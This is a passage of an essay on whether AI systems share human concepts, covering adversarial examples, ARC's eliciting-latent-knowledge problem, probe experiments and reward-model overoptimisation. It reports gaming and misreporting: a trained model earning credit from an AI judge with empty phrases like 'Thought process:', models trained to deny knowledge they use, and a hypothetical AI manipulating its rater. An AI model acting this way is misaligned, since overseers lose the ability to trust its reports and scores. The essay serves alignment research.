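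Another participant guessed at how this could happen, without direct evidence from inside the program. The correct method is to list every empty point beside the group (its liberties) and count each once. A simpler method passes from stone to stone and adds up the liberties along the way, without recording which stones it has already visited. This works for a group shaped like a branching tree. On a ring, the method can count the same stones' liberties again on each round, so a group with two liberties would appear to have six after three rounds. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, so training would do little to correct the error. A third participant thought that the program had almost learned the natural abstraction and that training it to be more robust would probably bring it closer.

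The case is stronger evidence of a mismatch in concepts than most adversarial photographs. The program receives the whole board exactly and has the same rules and aim as its opponents. The valley of confused abstractions can't easily explain the mismatch either, since the program was far beyond human strength overall. The mismatch also differs from the one Krueger describes, because the program lacked a human concept and there is no sign that it had found a better one. But its experience differed from a person's, because it had to work out from its games which groups were in danger, while people learn the rule for capturing stones explicitly and can apply it to a shape they have never seen.

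## What the findings say about eliciting latent knowledge

People could find KataGo's blind spot because any player could see the whole board. They will not always be able to see what matters, and when they cannot, they have to get the information from the model itself. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of doing that reliably. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

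### A diamond and two reporters

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that operates a vault protecting a diamond. Its main part is a predictor, which predicts what the camera will show next from the recording so far and a proposed series of actions. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge each plan by its predicted video. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera would look like a success.

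The predictor can foresee that video only if its calculations somehow reflect the picture in front of the lens. In that sense it knows about the trick. ARC's idea is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

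- A direct translator finds whatever in the predictor corresponds to the diamond and reports it in human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator disagree when a trick fools people, which is when people most need the reporter. The training score does not distinguish them if every label is correct, and it favors the human simulator if people mislabel a case, because the simulator repeats their mistake. Researchers still use the distinction between these two reporters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for instance, uses it to introduce a method that trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, in the hope of later getting the answers an ideal evaluator would want.

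### Why a mismatch could favour the simulator

Before the report appeared, Paul Christiano had argued that the human simulator might be easier to learn if the predictor and the person have different world models. A world model here is a set of possible states of the world, with a probability for each and a rule for what the camera would show. Suppose the person thinks in terms of whole objects and the predictor does not. To answer a question q, the two reporters compute

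direct translator: answer(q, c(s′))

human simulator: answer(q, s)

Here s′ is the state of the world as the predictor infers it, c is a function that converts this state into human terms, and s is the state that a person would infer from the video. The direct translator needs c, which may get longer as the predictor becomes stranger. The human simulator instead needs the person's world model, which stays the same size. If training favours the simpler of two functions that fit the data equally well, it will favour the simulator when the ontology gap is wide enough.

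Christiano and colleagues give an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are on in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they recognise a few kinds of object from how these counts change. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human simulator has to store only how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly, and it is the simpler of the two once the objects are large enough.

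This shows that the bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. ARC was looking for a method that works in the worst case, so a possible failure was enough to reject a proposal. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, c should be short and the problem much milder. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that large models mostly use human concepts. They worried most about a "messy" mismatch, in which nothing in the model resembles what a person would call an abstraction. For example, they sketch a model that reasons directly about a "messy tapestry of correlations".

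That phrase would fit a network full of non-robust features, but the main text of the ARC report mentions neither them nor adversarial examples. It illustrates the mismatch with physics and with language models. Later readers made parts of the connection. In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo worries that new concepts could suddenly break a translator that had been working, but doesn't mention adversarial examples. Stanislav Fort discusses them in *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, but relates them to alignment in general, not to ELK. The step from non-robust features to ELK therefore still needs an argument.

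### A faint pattern in the camera image

This invented case shows what such an argument would have to establish. Suppose a real diamond scatters light and leaves a pattern too faint for people to see in the camera image. Half of all recordings contain the diamond, and the pattern appears in 98% of those and 2% of the rest. So when the pattern appears, the diamond is there 98% of the time. The predictor relies on the pattern. What should an honest reporter say when the pattern appears?

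The answer depends on what else the predictor does with the pattern. One possible predictor combines the pattern with other evidence to set an internal quantity that stands for the diamond's position. It then uses this quantity to predict many things, such as the reading of a scale under the pedestal or what the camera will show if a guard picks the diamond up. For this predictor, "the diamond is there" is a translation of the internal quantity, and the pattern is only evidence of the diamond's position, as the hawk's way of flying is evidence for the birdwatcher.

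Another possible predictor has learned only that recordings with the pattern usually continue with a bright spot in the middle of the picture. Nothing inside it represents the diamond. An accurate report would be that the image contains a pattern that accompanied the diamond in 98% of past recordings. "The diamond is there" adds a conclusion that the predictor never computed. That conclusion is usually right, but it is a guess based on correlation.

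Training might not reveal the difference. If the pattern matched the label in every training case, a reporter that looked only for the pattern would get a perfect score. It would not be a human simulator, since people cannot see the pattern, and it would be a direct translator only if the predictor represented the diamond in that way.

Now suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a glass copy and adds the pattern to the camera signal. This adversarial perturbation fools the predictor, which relies only on the pattern. The reporter's answer, that the diamond is still there, is false. But this is not a failure of ELK as ARC defines it, because a failure requires the model to know that the answer is false. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but one sign they list is that the model's computation contains a feature "robustly correlated" with the fact in question,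 and that this correlation helps to explain the model's success. A pattern that a thief can add at will is a poor candidate for such a feature. The predictor is mistaken, and even a reporter that translated its beliefs perfectly would give the same false answer.

Their discussion of miasma suggests a rule for harder cases. They imagine people who believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, and an AI that predicts illness using viruses. If ten guests at a party catch flu, the AI may say that miasma was present, because something real causes the illnesses that people attribute to miasma. If somebody poisoned the guests, the AI should not say this, even though people would draw the same conclusion from what they saw. An honest answer therefore depends on what produced the evidence. In the vault example, if the predictor's calculations distinguish a pattern made by the diamond from one added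 by a thief, the reporter should report the difference. If the calculations are the same in both cases, no reporter can recover it.

### Concepts to teach and cues to list

The virus example also illustrates how a model could have a concept that people lack but could learn. Someone who believes in miasma can learn about viruses, though the explanation may take years, and can then predict who is likely to fall ill next and think of new ways to prevent illness.

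Christiano and colleagues doubt that safety requires such explanations. They limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. Suppose a plan corrupts the camera by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows. The reporter has to indicate that the camera no longer shows what is in the room, but it does not have to explain the physics. For events that people have no way to ask about, Christiano and colleagues would accept "it just happened by chance" as an answer.

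A cue that is only a correlation presents a different difficulty. Anyone who knows that the faint pattern goes with diamonds, and can measure it, has all the information about it that the pattern-matching predictor uses, so there is no further theory to teach. A single such cue is harmless enough, since an engineer could write it down and warn people not to rely on it. But if a predictor consisted only of many thousands of these cues, no part of it would correspond to the diamond. The question of whether the diamond is there would have only a statistical answer, so it would be unclear what a direct translator was supposed to translate.

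The experiments on photographs are evidence that networks use individual cues like this, but not that a network can rely on them alone. Standard models also respond to recognisable shapes, as the tests with blurred pictures and multi-resolution attacks showed. The vault's predictor also has a harder task than a classifier. It has to predict what happens when somebody lifts, hides or swaps the diamond, and a faint pattern in the present image gives little help with that. Training for such a task should reward keeping track of the diamond itself.

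### Reading a language model's knowledge from its activity

Researchers have tested a simpler form of ELK on language models, using probes. A probe is a small classifier, usually a weighted sum, meant to read a fact from a model's internal activity. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. For example, a model answering an addition problem for Bob accepted a total only if its first digit was one too high.

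The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This recreates the ambiguity between the two reporters, because a probe trained only on Alice could learn either what is true or what the model is about to say. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, which recovers about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the questions were no harder than those used in training, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap.

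The probes worked best in the models' middle layers, but in later layers they sometimes followed the model's false answer. In most of the models, the researchers had trained only a small add-on. When they retrained all the weights, the share of the gap that the best probe closed fell from 76% to 69%.

These probes were trained with correct labels for the easy questions, and truth is much harder to find without labels. One method that doesn't use labels, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in a model's activity along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. Mallen and colleagues applied it as its designers intended, to all the questions including Bob's, and it recovered only 15% of the gap.

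In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods that use either no labels or labels from a much easier task, such as comparing two numbers, and found none of them reliable. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, the output of all but one family of methods matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. In a test with maths problems, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points, whereas extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five and a change of tense by less than two.

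The test with the character comes close to ARC's worry, since a method that should find the truth finds what somebody believes. But the methods were misled by concepts that people easily understand. The models represented political leaning and agreement so prominently that the methods found these instead of truth. Canavan and colleagues add that such a failure could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the correct answers.

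Probes may find little knowledge that a model's output does not already show. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe scored 0.96 on kinds of argument absent from its training data, while the strength of the model's preference for "yes" over "no" scored 0.89 without a probe. That preference was weaker for invalid conclusions, but never weak enough to produce a "no". Shifting the threshold between the two answers by a fixed amount raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. In a model about 13 times larger, the probe's advantage over the output shrank to less than 0.01.

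The same researchers asked the small model to follow an ant through a long series of moves on a grid and judge a claim about where it ended up, which the model could not do. The output scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, the output scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The long-path result resembles the case of the fooled predictor, because a better way of reading the model does not help much if the model has not worked out the answer.

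Researchers located ordinary human concepts such as truth fairly easily when they had correct answers to simpler questions of the same kind, and often failed when they did not. They also knew what they were looking for in all these experiments, even those on models trained to conceal something. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes work by Cywiński and colleagues on models that use a secret word, or the user's gender, while denying that they know it. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so human concepts may be easier to find in them than in a predictor trained only on camera recordings. An experiment closer to ARC's problem would train such a predictor, give it a cue that people cannot see, and test whether a probe for "the diamond is there" still gives the right answer after someone fakes the cue.

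## Whether the mismatch matters when an AI optimises

In the vault example, the predictor goes wrong because a thief fakes the pattern it relies on. An AI that chooses its own plans might go wrong without a thief. If it compares many plans and picks the one that scores highest on a learned concept such as "the diamond is safe", it can end up with a plan that scores well only because the concept is faulty. In 2018, before the training experiments on non-robust features, alignment writers were arguing about how likely this is.

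### The argument over squiggles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, expected networks to learn "weird squiggles" along with what people meant to teach them. In a comment on Paul Christiano's research plans, which *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes, he described inputs that look typical of the training data but get the wrong answer, like adversarial examples. He did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. He also expected a capable AI to run into them without an attacker's help, because a plan that achieves something difficult is unusual compared with a random plan and may be unusual in other ways too. An AI that searches for such plans will therefore keep meeting inputs unlike its training data.

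Christiano answered that classifying every slightly altered photograph correctly probably takes a larger network, and so more data, than classifying most photographs correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues measured how adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers improve as networks and training sets grow. Their best network classified 74% of pictures correctly under strong attack, compared with the 46% that Mądry and colleagues had reached in 2017. They projected that accuracy would level off at about 90%. They estimated that people would level off near the same point, because some attacks really do change what a picture shows. Larger networks and more data therefore help, as Christiano expected, but Bartoldson and colleagues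 projected that scaling up would be an impractical way to close the rest of the gap.

Christiano's wider plan did not depend on removing every flaw. He proposed to keep training the AI on the unusual inputs it produces. Learning theory offers guarantees for some methods of this kind, in the form

total loss over T rounds ≤ total loss of the best available model + R(T)

where R(T), called the regret, grows more slowly than T. If R(T) is 10√T, for example, the average extra loss per round is at most 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. But this limits only the total, and a single round could still go disastrously wrong.

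Christiano considered such failures the harder problem, especially if a model mistakenly dismantles the mechanism meant to correct it. He hoped to train models to stay well away from anything irreversible, which they could do without matching human concepts exactly. Another participant doubted that anyone could separate this caution from the rest of a large task, such as preventing nuclear war. Many small decisions based on the same faulty model could go wrong together. Christiano thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment methods will scale up well, and took Yudkowsky to be over 90% confident that they won't.

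As a rough gauge of how hard such problems are, Yudkowsky wrote that if Christiano were right, generative adversarial networks (GANs) would have worked more or less the first time. A GAN has a generator that makes pictures and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real photographs. Christiano replied that, according to Ian Goodfellow, GANs worked on the night Goodfellow thought of them. Pope (2023), in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, counts this among the cases where machine learning proved easier than Yudkowsky expected, and expects alignment to be easier too. But getting a method to work is different from removing its rare failures, so the example has little bearing on squiggles.

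### Faces and noses

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. If an AI's goals left out just one component, such as boredom, it might fill the future with repetitions of one pleasant experience. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that networks trained on examples don't make this kind of mistake. A face without a nose no longer looks like a normal face, but image generators trained on photographs of faces don't leave out noses. She showed eight generated faces, not specially chosen, as examples, but acknowledged that she had once seen one made of neon green goo.

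A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Grace expected an AI trained on many examples to make much smaller errors, perhaps no larger than the differences between one person's values and another's. She noted one important exception, an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want.

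Whether a small error is harmless depends on what it affects. In a discussion of an earlier post by Grace, John Wentworth sketched a toy model of this. Near the best possible outcome, the value lost is roughly

½(λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …)

where each d is the distance from the best outcome in one respect, and each λ measures how much people care about that respect. An error of 1 costs only 0.005 if λ is 0.01, but it costs 500 if λ is 1,000. Training examples can keep an error small only if they vary in the relevant respect, and an optimising AI may change things that were the same in every example.

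Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a different objection. "Wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human," he wrote. He accepted that AI can learn what a face is, but thought that an AI asked for the most facelike thing possible would produce something unlike a human face.

Several people replied that nobody uses a generator this way. One took "most facelike" to mean the most typical face and set the random input of the GAN StyleGAN2-ADA to zero, which produced an ordinary face. Soares probably meant the picture that gets the highest score from a classifier or discriminator. Searching for that picture would probably produce something grotesque, but people who want a picture of a face have no reason to search for it.

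Soares's defenders answered that people do want the highest score when they ask an AI for a good plan. One of them pointed out that the most probable essay is a single word, or the same word repeated if the length is fixed. Someone who wants an excellent essay needs a reliable judge of quality as well as a model of typical essays.

Modern image generators combine the two. They can balance how typical a result x is, written as its probability p(x), against a score s(x) for how well it fits the request:

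maximise log p(x) + w·s(x)

Suppose a sensible plan has a log p of −10 and a score of 1, while a plan that exploits a flaw in the scorer has a log p of −40 and a score of 4. The second plan wins only if the weight w on the score is above 10. One of Soares's critics acknowledged that planners based on this kind of generator behave similarly. As the weight increases, the plans get higher scores but become less realistic.

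Keeping w low is safe but limits what the AI can do. One defender predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would have difficulty producing good faces, however well the scorer recognised them. An AI asked for something unprecedented, such as a new way to cure a disease, would have a similar difficulty. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gave a more extreme example. Suppose random button presses get past the first boss in a video game less than once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. If a model is trained on a million random games, none of them will get that far, so the model's predictions about what a winning game looks like will have no basis in its training data.

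Ege Erdil raised another difference between faces and plans. People are nearly perfect judges of whether a picture shows a normal face, but much worse at judging whether a plan would turn out well. An AI that learned their judgements of plans perfectly would learn their mistakes too. This objection would hold even if networks had no squiggles.

### Two ways to reach a flaw

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. A commenter on an earlier discussion distinguished two forms. In adversarial Goodhart, someone who wants the measure to fail looks for a case where it does. In extremal Goodhart, hard optimisation reaches extreme cases where the measure no longer tracks what it is supposed to measure, even though nobody is looking for a flaw.

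Adversarial examples are of the first form, while an AI that pursues an imperfect idea of the good is of the second. The commenter therefore saw some reason for optimism. Adversarial examples prove that networks and people sometimes disagree dramatically, but perhaps only an adversary would find such cases.

How much comfort this offers depends on how rare the flaws are and how thoroughly the AI searches. Suppose one plan in a million exploits a flaw and gets a higher score than any honest plan. An AI that picks the best of n random plans will choose a flawed one whenever its sample contains one, which happens with probability

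1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

This probability is about 0.1% for a thousand plans, 63% for a million and 99.995% for ten million. If the flawed plans scored only as well as a mediocre honest plan, the search would almost never choose one, however many plans it considered. Ordinary adversarial examples don't show which case is more realistic. They show that a small change to almost any photograph can produce a wrong answer, but the input with the highest score overall could still be something people would approve of.

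As a test, the commenter proposed finding the picture that a classifier rates as most catlike and seeing whether it looks like a cat. If it does, the world that an AI rates as best might also look good to people.

### The most catlike picture

Optimising a picture for a standard model usually doesn't produce a meaningful image. The commenter had already found a warning, in a guide to visualising what networks respond to, that simply optimising a picture gives "an image full of noise and nonsensical high-frequency patterns". Engstrom and colleagues also got mostly meaningless pictures from standard models.

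These searches were designed only to raise a score, not to fool anyone, but they used the same gradients that attackers use and produced pictures that people could not recognise. For standard classifiers, then, an adversary's intention makes little difference. How the search is set up matters more, since Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution attacks produced recognisable images from standard models too.

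Robust models do better. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how Mądry and colleagues attacked a robust classifier of handwritten digits with larger and larger changes. Once the changes were large enough to fool the classifier often, they resembled what a person would do to disguise a digit, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7, or the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. Some meaningless specks remained, and the researchers warned that other kinds of attack could still succeed.

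But a picture can be recognisable without being what anyone wanted. When Kaur and colleagues used a smoothed classifier to generate a solar dish, they got several overlapping dishes. More dish-like parts gave more evidence for the label, and the score didn't require the parts to form one sensible object. A plan with the same fault would contain recognisably good things arranged in a way nobody would choose. The comparison of models that disagreed over lions and race cars found that robust models also confidently mislabel some pictures far from their training data. These models pass the commenter's test in many cases, but not reliably enough to support the analogy with a perfect world.

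### Reward models

Language models provide a more direct test, because their developers routinely optimise them against a learned idea of quality. The developers first train a network, called a reward model, on people's judgements so that it can score a language model's answers. They then train the language model to get higher scores.

In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when this goes too far. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised language models against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they simply picked the best of n answers, the large model's score followed the formula

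gain = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline, which fits Christiano's view of squiggles.

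Zhao and colleagues ran into a more striking failure in 2025 while training a language model to solve problems, with another language model judging its answers against a reference solution. The model being trained began to reply with only an opening phrase such as "Thought process:", and the judge marked these replies correct. Further tests showed that such phrases, or even a single colon, could fool a range of leading models acting as judges.

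Ordinary training exploited the flaw because doing so raised the score, even though nobody was attacking the judge. This is extremal Goodhart in practice. The flaw was not alien, though, because anyone can see that "Thought process:" is not a solution, and can understand how a judge that associates such phrases with careful answers might go wrong. The case shows that optimisation can exploit a faulty concept, but it offers no evidence that the judge was using patterns people cannot perceive.

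### Whether training can remove the flaws

Zack Davis wrote *Ironing Out the Squiggles* partly to ask who had been right in 2018. Encouraged by Gaziv and colleagues' results, he tentatively concluded that non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry explain most adversarial examples, and that better training methods, perhaps with more computing power, could fix them. He did not think this made alignment easy. He warned that a function can judge actions correctly on nearly all natural inputs and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search.

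One reader objected that adversarial training seemed to patch particular weaknesses without fixing their cause. Adversarial training also requires researchers to define what the attacker may do. For photographs, they can limit the change in each pixel to ε, but an AI trying to improve the whole world could change almost anything.

Adversarial training also needs correct labels. Image researchers assume that a photograph keeps its label after a small change, but a small change to a plan may change its correct label. Moving the decimal point in a prescription, for example, can make a safe dose poisonous. People could judge each altered plan, but the reader thought this would be slow and expensive, and worried that human judgement might also be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

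Another reader doubted that a robust classifier is possible for many categories that matter in practice, such as profitable business plans, because a tiny change to a plan can completely alter its outcome. Davis replied that there is still a fact about which plans make money, and blamed the learning methods for failing to capture it. Both could be right, because a correct boundary may exist and still be too intricate for a network to learn from any practical number of examples.

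Work on reward models has made some progress on both difficulties. Zhao and colleagues added thousands of empty opening phrases, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data, and the new judge resisted the tricks they tested. This deals with a known attack. In the same year, Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to find new ones by searching for answers that one reward model rated highly and another did not. They treated the disagreement as a sign that the answer was bad, so no person had to label it. Training on these answers made the reward models harder to exploit. But the method will miss any flaw that both reward models share, and the transfer of adversarial examples between image classifiers suggests that such flaws may be common.

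### Values that guide a search

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects the assumption that an AI's values must be robust to a worst-case search. He illustrates this with two imaginary children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, while the other wants to work hard and behave well. At first they act alike. As the first child becomes cleverer, he looks for anything that would raise his mother's rating, including ways to manipulate her. The second child has no reason to look for these, because manipulating his mother is not a way to work hard or behave well.

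The first child suffers from an extreme form of the optimiser's curse. Suppose all the available plans are equally good and the errors in their ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best-rated of ten plans will be overrated by about 1.5 on average, and the best-rated of a million by about 4.9. Searching more widely selects for larger errors, even when nobody intends it. Turner accepts that the second child will sometimes overrate a plan, but the child won't look for the plans he overrates most.

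In Turner's account, a value is a collection of learned influences on decisions. A person who likes sweets might have thousands of small habits of thought that lead to buying and eating them, and would still like sweets after losing a few of these habits. The person also would not want a plan that stimulated their liking as strongly as possible without providing any sweets. Turner thinks an AI that values diamonds could likewise predict that certain lines of thought would trick it and leave it with fewer diamonds, and so would avoid them. Pope contrasts training an AI with computer security, where engineers must assume that an enemy will find any flaw. He thinks training is more like raising a child, since the AI itself does not want to be tricked.

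One critic replied that Turner was really arguing against simple judges that never change and that face a huge range of strange plans. A judge made up of a billion learned patterns could also lose a few without much harm. Another critic argued that if its values are far enough off, the AI modelled on the second child is dangerous too, because it will compete with people for resources to pursue them. Turner agrees that an AI with the wrong values could be disastrous, but claims that a small imperfection in its values need not be.

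Turner's argument works best for errors that the AI can recognise as errors, and a mismatch in concepts may not be one. Suppose an AI's concept of a diamond also covers a certain kind of glass. If it considers a plan to make a lot of that glass, it predicts a lot of diamonds. That prediction is correct by its own concept, so it has no reason to avoid the plan. Turner's sketch of such an AI does put less optimisation pressure on the concept, because the program doesn't search for the best plan. It considers five changes to its plan at a time and accepts the first that should yield more diamonds. But it still favours plans that produce more of whatever its concept counts as a diamond, and the glass may be easier to make.

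Turner also limits his criticism to what a trained AI searches for, not the search that training performs. Zhao and colleagues' language model did not need a goal of fooling its judge, because training reinforced the empty phrases once they scored well. Turner proposes to build a diamond-making AI by rewarding an already trained model for collecting diamonds. His proposal therefore depends on the model acquiring a concept of diamonds close to the human one before it becomes capable enough to find cases where the two concepts differ.
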